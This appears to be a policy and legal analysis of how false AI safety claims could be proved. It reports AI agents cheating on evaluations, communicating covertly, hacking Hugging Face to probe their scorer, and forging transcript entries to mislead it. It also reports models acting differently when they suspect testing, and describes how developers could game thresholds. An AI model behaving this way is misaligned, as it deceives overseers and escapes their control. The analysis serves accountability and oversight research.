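It is hard to say how to score an attempt in which a model cheats. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

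METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

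METR published all three numbers. A developer that had run the same tests could have published only the first and truthfully said that it followed METR's standard method. Officials worried about AI that works for weeks without supervision would probably have been reassured, and they would not have learned that the result depended on a scoring rule. A developer trying to impress customers could have published the 71-hour figure just as truthfully.

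### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

The second case involves no cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and a model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. It reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long sessions so the model doesn't lose track of them.

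The harness affected Astra's score far more than its reasoning setting did. In the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% on the low setting to 62.7% on the highest. In the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, even with reasoning off. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize considers both scores valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. OpenAI had a reasonable case for using the Provider Adapter score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI had published in July, explained that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move. With that reasoning kept and long sessions summarised, as in OpenAI's own products, GPT-5.6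 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model, gave only the 99.9% score. A footnote disclosed that OpenAI had used its own harness, which it said changed two settings to better match real-world performance. The page's comparison table put that score next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. A reader of the table would have concluded that the new model scored almost 13 times as high as the old one. In the Standard harness it scored 8 times as high, which is still a large improvement. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning the harnesses.

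OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, which is not a safety test. A developer testing for a dangerous ability has an incentive to get a low score. If scores on a hacking test depended on the harness in the same way, a developer with a threshold of 80% could run the test in a basic harness, report 62.7% and announce that its model was below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits it to testing for dangerous abilities with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, the highest settings and "the best presently-available scaffolds", meaning harnesses and similar support. If OpenAI used the basic harness and then certified that it had followed its framework, the certificate would be false. A developer without such a commitment could report the same score without making a false statement.

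A court might still find the 62.7% misleading, because SB 53, securities law and consumer-protection law all cover misleading statements as well as false ones. If the developer had run both set-ups and published only the lower score, the higher score would be in its files, and its conduct would look a lot like that of POM Wonderful, which advertised one heart study and left out two others.

A developer that never tried the better harness has no result to hide. A prosecutor in California could still argue that readers assume a developer has seriously tried to find out what its model can do, and that this developer had not. The good-faith exception would then depend on what a reasonable developer knew at the time. After OpenAI's July 2026 article, any developer that discarded its model's reasoning during a safety test would find it hard to claim that nobody knew this could matter.

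### Four kinds of safety statement

Some safety statements are much easier to prove false than others. The table sorts them into four kinds and shows how the *Omnicare* rule on opinions and SB 53's good-faith exception affect them. The quotations are invented, but most are based on statements that OpenAI has made.

| Kind | Example | What would make it false | *Omnicare* rule on opinions | Good-faith exception in SB 53 |
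|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of record | "We ran 34 of the 40 challenges" | The developer's records show otherwise | Does not apply | Excuses a slip that reasonable care would have missed |
| Measured result | "The model solved 90% of them" | The test gave a different number, or differed from the one described | Does not apply | Excuses an honest error in a careful test |
| Judgement | "The model is below our threshold" | The developer does not believe it, or has misstated or hidden its basis | Protects a sincere opinion with a fair basis | Excuses a sincere judgement after reasonable testing |
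| Promise | "We will not release the model until our safeguards are adequate" | The developer does not intend to keep it | Protects a sincere intention | Excuses a sincere promise, but not the act of breaking the framework |

Statements about recorded facts are the easiest to check. For example, OpenAI reported that testers spent 1,375 hours looking for methods that would each get past its safeguards on every forbidden request, and found six that fully worked. Timesheets and the testers' submissions would show whether that was true. The accident rates that Massey Energy reported to its investors were also recorded facts.

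A measured result is true or false only for a particular test, and each detail a developer gives about that test is another claim that could be false. "The model scored 90%" is false only if the developer never got that score. "The model solved 90% of 34 challenges, with one attempt at each and no access to the source code" would also be false if the model had two attempts or could read the code. A developer worried about lawsuits might reasonably decide to describe its tests in less detail.

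Judgements about whether a model has crossed a threshold matter most, because developers use them to decide whether to release it, and they are the hardest statements to prove false. OpenAI first said that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. *Path to Astra* reported that, after more tests, OpenAI believed the model had. The new evidence did not make the earlier statement false, since "might" covers both outcomes. OpenAI also said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level. That would be false only if OpenAI could have ruled it out.

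Those two statements erred on the side of caution, but commercial pressure usually pushes developers to be less cautious. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as writing that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. But if it had made a borderline call in its own favour, an outsider would have found it very hard to prove that anything it published was false.

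The *Omnicare* rule and the good-faith exception both protect a sincere judgement, but the exception protects less, because a court would also ask whether the developer acted reasonably. That could include whether it tested a helpful-only version, how hard it tried, and which harness it used. In California, these choices could therefore become the main issue in a lawsuit. The state would still have to persuade a judge that they were unreasonable, and the field has few agreed standards to compare them with.

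A sincere promise does not become false when the developer breaks it, but a later claim to have kept it can be false. How easily a court could find that claim false depends on the wording of the promise. Records can show whether a developer followed a framework that promises "we will test every model with at least 16 attempts", but whether it followed one that promises "we will test appropriately" is a matter of judgement. When a framework can be read in two ways, the developer may be able to choose the reading under which it complied.

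### What OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI announced in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it was the first model the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of leaving out some of those safeguards and so breaking the law.

OpenAI's framework includes a table of the danger that each ability creates and the safeguards that OpenAI will require. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards are security controls, protection against misuse, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop a model with aims that OpenAI did not intend from causing harm inside the company. In the column for dangers, OpenAI warns in a sentence beginning "In conjunction with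 a Long-range Autonomy capability" that a model with both abilities could get around its monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI argued that the safeguards against misalignment apply only when a model has both abilities. In a note added to the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had always intended this reading, and that it would clarify future versions. Since it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, it concluded that the safeguards were not required.

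The framework partly supports this reading. OpenAI calls the items in the safeguards column "guidelines" and says elsewhere that it chooses safeguards based on how each danger could arise. In a separate entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has High ability in any tracked area. That entry would add little if High hacking ability were always enough to require those safeguards.

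The critics replied that the safeguards column contains no such condition. The phrase about autonomy is in the description of the danger, and nobody thinks it limits the other two requirements in the same cell. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Gallagher reports that the commentators thezvi and Steven Adler agreed with him.

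An outsider had also interpreted the passage long before anyone had a reason to argue about it. In April 2025, when the framework came out, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High cyber ability triggers safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, "probably". Both sides could cite the post, since it supports the critics' reading, but "probably" supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear.

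If the critics are right about the wording, the main remaining question is whether OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", a term the framework does not define. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for the kind of report the framework requires.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its claim to have complied depends on its judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the same document, it said the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that one of OpenAI's earlier, weaker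 models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts had confirmed its conclusion.

To prove that OpenAI made a false statement about its compliance, California would therefore have to show that OpenAI's reading, or its judgement about autonomy, was wrong and unreasonable. The good-faith exception would probably protect a company that chose the more convenient of two plausible readings and believed it. OpenAI also wrote the text, so the best evidence of what it meant is in its own files and its staff's memories. Because OpenAI explained its reading in the system card, the state would have trouble arguing that it misled anyone who read the whole document, although someone who read only the introduction might well have thought that every safeguard was in place.

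A safety framework is not a contract, so the state may not be able to rely on the rule that courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. When a law imposes penalties, courts also tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor. Consumer law is tougher on claims with two meanings, but it would help only if the FTC could show that customers chose OpenAI's products partly because the company claims to follow its framework.

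Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the affair was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when it needs to, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it. OpenAI could have clarified the sentence at any time before the release. Other developers could draw the less helpful lesson that an unclear sentence is safer for them than a clear one.

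### How specific the frameworks are

Unclear commitments are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on each criterion would have scored 54%.

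The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria that cover much more than clarity, and the researchers say that scoring involved subjective judgement. Their findings about wording are more relevant to whether a statement about compliance can be false. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that this vagueness makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, and that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

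METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the same twelve companies' policies and found thresholds for dangerous abilities in nine and a commitment to full elicitation in seven. The other five companies could therefore use a weak test without contradicting their policies on elicitation. Only xAI and a smaller company, Magic, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility" while the science is immature.

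Frameworks have changed since those studies, but they have not always become more precise. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to satisfy it. By her account, this framework defines levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In its July 2026 report card, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the advocacy group Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and the strong elicitation in some of its tests. It also urged the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to levels of risk.

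### Making more statements capable of being false

Supporters of liability can reply that this vagueness is fixable. If lawmakers or the industry agreed on standard test protocols, and developers had to state how much elicitation they had done and set their thresholds before testing, many statements that now express judgements would instead report facts and measured results.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 against its CB-2 threshold, the biologists on its panel gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4. If Anthropic had announced before the test that a median of 3 would cross the threshold, the statement "the model does not cross it" could have been checked against the panel's scores. The announcement would also have answered thezvi's question about what score would have been high enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories to define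 measurable levels of risk.

xAI's experience shows what a number can achieve. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anybody could see that this was above the limit. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the argument moved from the number to the rule's scope, but at least the public knew what the argument was about. xAI later released another model that scored 49%, according to Gallagher. A pass by one point may mean that the company improved the model until it was honest enough, or that it found a set-up that gave a convenient score. The statement "it scored below our limit" is true either way.

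Fixed numbers have other weaknesses. A benchmark measures a substitute for the danger, so a model can be dangerous below the limit or harmless above it. Elicitation also improves quickly (two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score), so a protocol that was demanding in January may be lax by July. Developers can manage the second problem by stating their methods and the date. "With these methods, in January, the model scored 40%" stays true, although readers should rely on it less as time passes.

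METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. METR used a standard protocol, with a rule for cheating that it had fixed in advance, but would not endorse the resulting figure of 11.3 hours. Under a law that required developers to publish only the result of an agreed protocol, the public would have seen just that figure.

A rule could instead require developers to report every set-up they tried and how much the result changed. ARC Prize has adopted a modest version of this and now publishes results from both harnesses with the conditions labelled. Under such a rule, a developer would have to sign a statement like "no set-up that we tried produced a higher score", which a single log file could disprove.

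## How could falsity be proved when results cannot be repeated?

Scientists often expose a false result by repeating the experiment, but outsiders can rarely repeat a frontier developer's test, and the developer itself would get a slightly different score each time. Anyone who wants to prove a safety statement false therefore has to rely mostly on records and on people who were present for the test. A log file can settle the dispute only if someone outside the company can read it.

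### Why an outsider cannot rerun the test

Outsiders usually can't repeat a developer's test because they don't have the model. Developers often test a helpful-only version that no customer can get, and some models never leave the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. A developer can also withdraw a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and told METR that even its own researchers could no longer use it.

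Developers also keep their most dangerous test questions secret, for good reasons. Publishing questions about growing viruses could help an attacker. It could also let later models learn the answers in training, so their scores would partly measure memory.

Developers often leave out the settings too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside tester had both reported the same result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

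Safeguards are another obstacle, even for an invited investigator. When METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records of the Hugging Face attack, the filters that block hacking requests hindered the analysis until OpenAI supplied a version without them.

Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 expressed that suspicion more often than the company's other recent models. If a university's copy of a test looks more artificial than the original, the model may behave better in the copy, and its behavior with customers may differ from both results.

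### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Even if an outsider overcame all these obstacles, the scores would still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had AI coding agents attempt the same 500 programming tasks ten times with identical settings. An agent's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 31.4%, but its single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. The variation persisted at "temperature 0", a setting that in theory makes a model give the same answer every time. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences grew into different solutions.

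Results on a single task vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work, one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs in which a model's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But on 16 of the 32 scenarios, the model passed in some runs and failed in others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents over three rounds. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points and their ranking barely changed, but an agent's result on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

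An average over hundreds of tasks is therefore fairly dependable, but many safety findings rest on a few hard tasks, such as completing a simulated network attack. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Scores from identical runs of a typical pairing varied more than the average scores of the six pairings did. To tell the pairings apart reliably, a tester would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Few developers could afford that many runs of a test that takes a panel of biologists 16 hours.

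Refusals vary as well. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each with different random seeds and temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome changed at least once between refusing, partly helping and complying. Part of this variation came from the changes in temperature and from occasional inconsistency in the AI that graded the answers. Frontier models may be steadier, but the claim that a model refused a request is still weak if the tester asked only once.

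### What a second result proves

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 30% of a 500-task hacking benchmark, and a university team with the same model and settings gets 33%. If each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of

1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points.

Two honestly conducted runs would then differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time. The gap would have to exceed about 4.2 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even a 10-point gap would rule out only chance as the explanation, because the developer could still say that the university used a better harness or that the model had changed since the test.

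Tests in which a model seldom succeeds are even harder to dispute. As the earlier calculation implies, a model that completes a simulated attack on 10% of its tries will fail all 16 tries about 19% of the time, so almost one in five honest developers would report that the model could not complete the attack. If a later tester succeeds on the third try, that shows the model is dangerous, but not that the developer lied.

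This variation also helps a dishonest developer. The agent that averaged 31.4% scored 28.8% on its lowest run. If the threshold were 30%, its developer could run the test ten times, publish the lowest score and withhold the other nine. The published score would be real, and an outsider who got 31% would attribute the difference to chance. Only the developer's logs would show the other nine runs.

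Repeating a test is still worthwhile. If outsiders repeated it twenty times and averaged 60% when the developer had reported 30%, a regulator would have good reason to demand the records.

### The evidence that remains

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What secrecy can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run logs | The developer, and any outside tester that kept copies | As long as the developer chooses | Prompts, dangerous answers, the model's reasoning |
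| Internal messages | The developer | From a day to many years, depending on its settings | Discussions with lawyers |
| Drafts of system cards | The developer | As long as it keeps old versions | Lawyers' comments |
| Staff testimony | Current and former employees | Until memories fade | Anything employees fear to disclose |
| Compelled documents | The developer, then the state or plaintiff | Usually until the case ends | Trade secrets, which judges often keep from the public |
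| Real incidents | The developer and the victim | Often only weeks for the victim's server logs | Details that would help other attackers |

Run logs are the best evidence for a measured result because they record each attempt and its score. They are also the easiest to lose, because SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years only what they redacted from published documents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where standards require makers of flight software to document every stage of development so that officials can audit it.

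Internal messages and drafts matter most when the disputed statement is a judgement, because they can show what people believed when they published it. If an early draft of a system card put a model above a threshold and the final version put it below, the drafts in between would show who made the change and what new evidence, if any, they had. Outsiders could compare three versions of Anthropic's prospectus because securities law made the company file each one publicly, but there is no such public record of system card drafts.

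US courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, but it may routinely delete them before then. When the games company Epic sued Google over its app store, many Google employees' chats were still set to delete after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge allowed the jury to assume that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. That remedy works only if somebody sues and proves that messages are missing.

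Staff can explain what the records leave out. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave the company a checklist of questions about its model and tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. The answers were also self-reports, but they were specific. If a company states in writing that it did not train a model to underperform on tests, one engineer's testimony could prove the statement false.

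A prosecutor can demand all of these records. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack within weeks. Destroying documents after a subpoena is a crime, and a judge can let the other side read trade secrets if it keeps them confidential. Redaction is therefore a much greater obstacle to the public than to a court. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) points out that even after outside institutes had evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, key parts of Anthropic's risk report remained redacted and nobody else could reproduce its safety claims. An ordinary reader of such a report may never find the inconsistency that would lead a prosecutor to open a case.

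Legal privilege is harder to overcome, because it generally keeps confidential legal advice from courts too. If a company's lawyers investigate an incident, a prosecutor may never see their notes from staff interviews, but can still question the same employees about the facts.

Incidents produce evidence that the developer does not control, since the victim has its own records. They can also reveal earlier warnings. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that during one training run its agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and that it had sometimes rewarded them for this. In one case, an agent copied the answer from the program it was supposed to recreate. Such facts help to show what a developer knew, or could have known, when it described its safeguards, which the attack alone would not show. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report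 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. A company cannot lie about an attack it has not noticed, but a court might find that it was unreasonable to claim its monitoring was good.

### How SB 53 protects employees who report

Since the developer holds most of the records, an employee is often the only person who knows that a statement contradicts them. SB 53 protects "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe, even if she is mistaken, either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A false system card on biological weapons would break SB 53, so a safety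 researcher who reported one would be protected.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not punish her for this or use a contract to stop her. She can sue if it retaliates, and the court may order it to pay her legal fees if she wins. The law does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper.

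Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Like Connecticut's quarterly summaries, these reports could show what directors knew when the company repeated a disputed claim.

The definition of a covered employee excludes many people who might notice a problem, including contractors and probably an engineer who maintains the servers that run the tests. The engineer can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. Federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official to report a suspected crime or other violation, so the engineer could lawfully describe the logs.

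Employees still have weak incentives to report. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases that bring in more than $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would leave little money to share. An employee who reports a developer risks her career in a small industry, and may also hold shares that would lose value.

### What METR learned from OpenAI's logs

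OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a secret message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

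METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. METR could test whether the set was complete because it also had a copy of the message board. It took a random sample of messages, found 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI ran the same test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then used a simpler search to choose about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, and gave them to METR. With these, METR could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent.

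A plaintiff who had received only the first 285 transcripts could not have known that most of the activity was missing. METR found out because it had two records of the same events and OpenAI had not used the same search to produce both. A court that orders a developer to hand over its test logs would need a similar second record, such as billing records showing how many runs took place.

The fuller set also changed the findings, because on the third visit METR discovered that agents had been faking entries in their own transcripts. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts, and found a way to make a log show one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the fakes it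 found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A developer could therefore hand over its logs honestly and still give a court a false record.

Access to the agents' reasoning also corrected the explanation for the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident their tasks were impossible. If OpenAI had put the earlier explanation in a safety statement, the statement would have been wrong, but the good-faith exception would very likely have covered it because the company was still investigating.

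METR left several matters unsettled:

- It could not question the model responsible for about 95% of the agents involved, so it could not test what the model would have done in other circumstances.
- It had to let GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model accounted for the other 5% of the agents, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.
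- It lost a little of the record, because the agents' software environments sometimes reset and wiped recent activity.
- It agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which did not include how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a pattern. It also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

A prosecutor would most want answers to the questions in the last item. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter argued that nobody should call the work independent because OpenAI controlled the text and future access. Another,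 answering a separate complaint that the investigation was too small and too narrow, pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team come back when its initial access proved insufficient. METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR's findings seem reliable on what the agents did, but they would be much less useful for deciding whether OpenAI had misled anybody, because METR never investigated that.

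### Volkswagen, Theranos and Cruise

Other companies have made false technical claims that outsiders could not easily check. The table shows how three of them came to light.

| Company | Claim | Who found the truth | How long it took | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Its diesel cars met US limits on nitrogen oxides | University researchers who tested the cars on the road, followed by California and federal regulators | About seven years from the first sales in 2008, and 16 months from the published road tests | $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties (2017), plus up to $14.7 billion for buybacks, compensation and clean-up |
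| Theranos | It could run many accurate tests on a few drops of blood | Employees who went to regulators and a reporter, and federal laboratory inspectors | About two years from its launch in pharmacies in 2013 | Loss of its laboratory certificate (2016); more than 11 years in prison for its founder, Elizabeth Holmes |
| Cruise | Its first reports on a robotaxi crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet | California's motor vehicle department, from the car's full video | Three weeks | Suspension of its driverless permits (2023); $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine (2024) |

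Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Researchers at West Virginia University avoided triggering it by fitting portable meters to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the cheating in September 2015, after an employee defied instructions and explained it to California officials and federal regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. About 40 employees had destroyed thousands of documents, but by then the cars were enough to prove the case.

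Part of this route exists for AI, because anyone can buy access to a released model and see how it behaves in ordinary use. Outsiders can therefore check a claim that it refuses certain requests, provided the terms of service allow it. The wording of the claim may still protect the developer. OpenAI reported that testers had found six complete ways past GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, so an outsider who found a seventh would not contradict the report. Intent would also be harder to show than it was for Volkswagen, whose software was evidence of a plan because somebody had to write it. A model can learn in training to behave better when a situation looks like a test, without anybody at the company intending it.

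Theranos is closer to a frontier developer, since its machines never left its control and customers could not judge their own results. Two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw that the machines failed quality checks. Shultz complained to New York State in 2014 and later became a source for the *Wall Street Journal*. In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories, and its inspectors arrived that month. They found a fault serious enough to put patients in "immediate jeopardy". SB 53 would protect an AI safety researcher who acted as Cheung did, but no US official has a general right, as laboratory inspectors do, to enter a frontier developer's premises and examine its test records. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it.

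The prosecution of Holmes also shows how a missing database can limit the evidence. In 2018 Theranos gave prosecutors an encrypted copy of its patients' test results, then dismantled the original system. Nobody could open the copy, so prosecutors never had an overall error rate. They relied instead on witnesses, inspectors' findings and individual patients' results. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the charges about patients.

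The truth about Cruise emerged fastest because the company had to report crashes and regulators could demand the car's video. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video the day after the crash. The motor vehicle department said it had seen only the part before the car began to drag the woman, and had learned of the rest from another agency. The department received the full recording within two weeks and soon suspended Cruise's permits, which hurt the company far more than the fines. SB 53 similarly requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official could compare such a report with the victim's records. Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access, for example, matched the transcripts METR read.

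None of these routes would work well for a claim like Anthropic's finding on CB-2. Outsiders cannot test the helpful-only model themselves, no inspector visits, and a dangerous conversation leaves no victim until somebody builds the weapon. The specialists who rated the model's help from 0 to 4 know more about that finding than anyone else outside Anthropic. If the company had misreported the median, they could discover it by comparing scores, but each may know only their own. SB 53's whistleblower clause also does not protect those who worked as contractors.

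## What has happened when developers were accused of misleading the public about safety?

California sued a frontier developer for allegedly misleading the public about safety less than eleven months after the state's ban on false safety statements took effect. By then, a watchdog group had accused the same developer of breaking SB 53, federal officials had opened an inquiry into the industry, and advocacy groups had sued five companies. No court had ruled on any of these disputes by late November 2026.

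### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by leaving out safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with High hacking ability. The accusation was about what OpenAI had done, but it also cast doubt on the system card's claim that OpenAI was activating the safeguards for that level.

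The group used only public documents to make its case, arguing that the system card did not match the framework.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", and defended its narrower reading of the framework. The Midas Project could not take the matter to court, because only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

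No state action over the accusation has become public since. An office with that policy can drop a complaint without explaining why, so outsiders may never learn whether investigators studied OpenAI's records and accepted its reading, or never examined them. The dispute has also given other developers with unclear frameworks no guidance on how the state would interpret those frameworks.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

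On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes an industry-wide investigation that followed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios, however, reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which would mean that something else prompted it.

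The FTC has not publicly named a statement it considers deceptive, so the developers have had no specific charge to answer. But this inquiry could cover statements that nobody else has challenged, because the FTC could demand evidence for similar claims from several developers and compare it.

Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. Even a successful one would usually bring no fine for a first deceptive statement.

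### Public Citizen and others v. five developers

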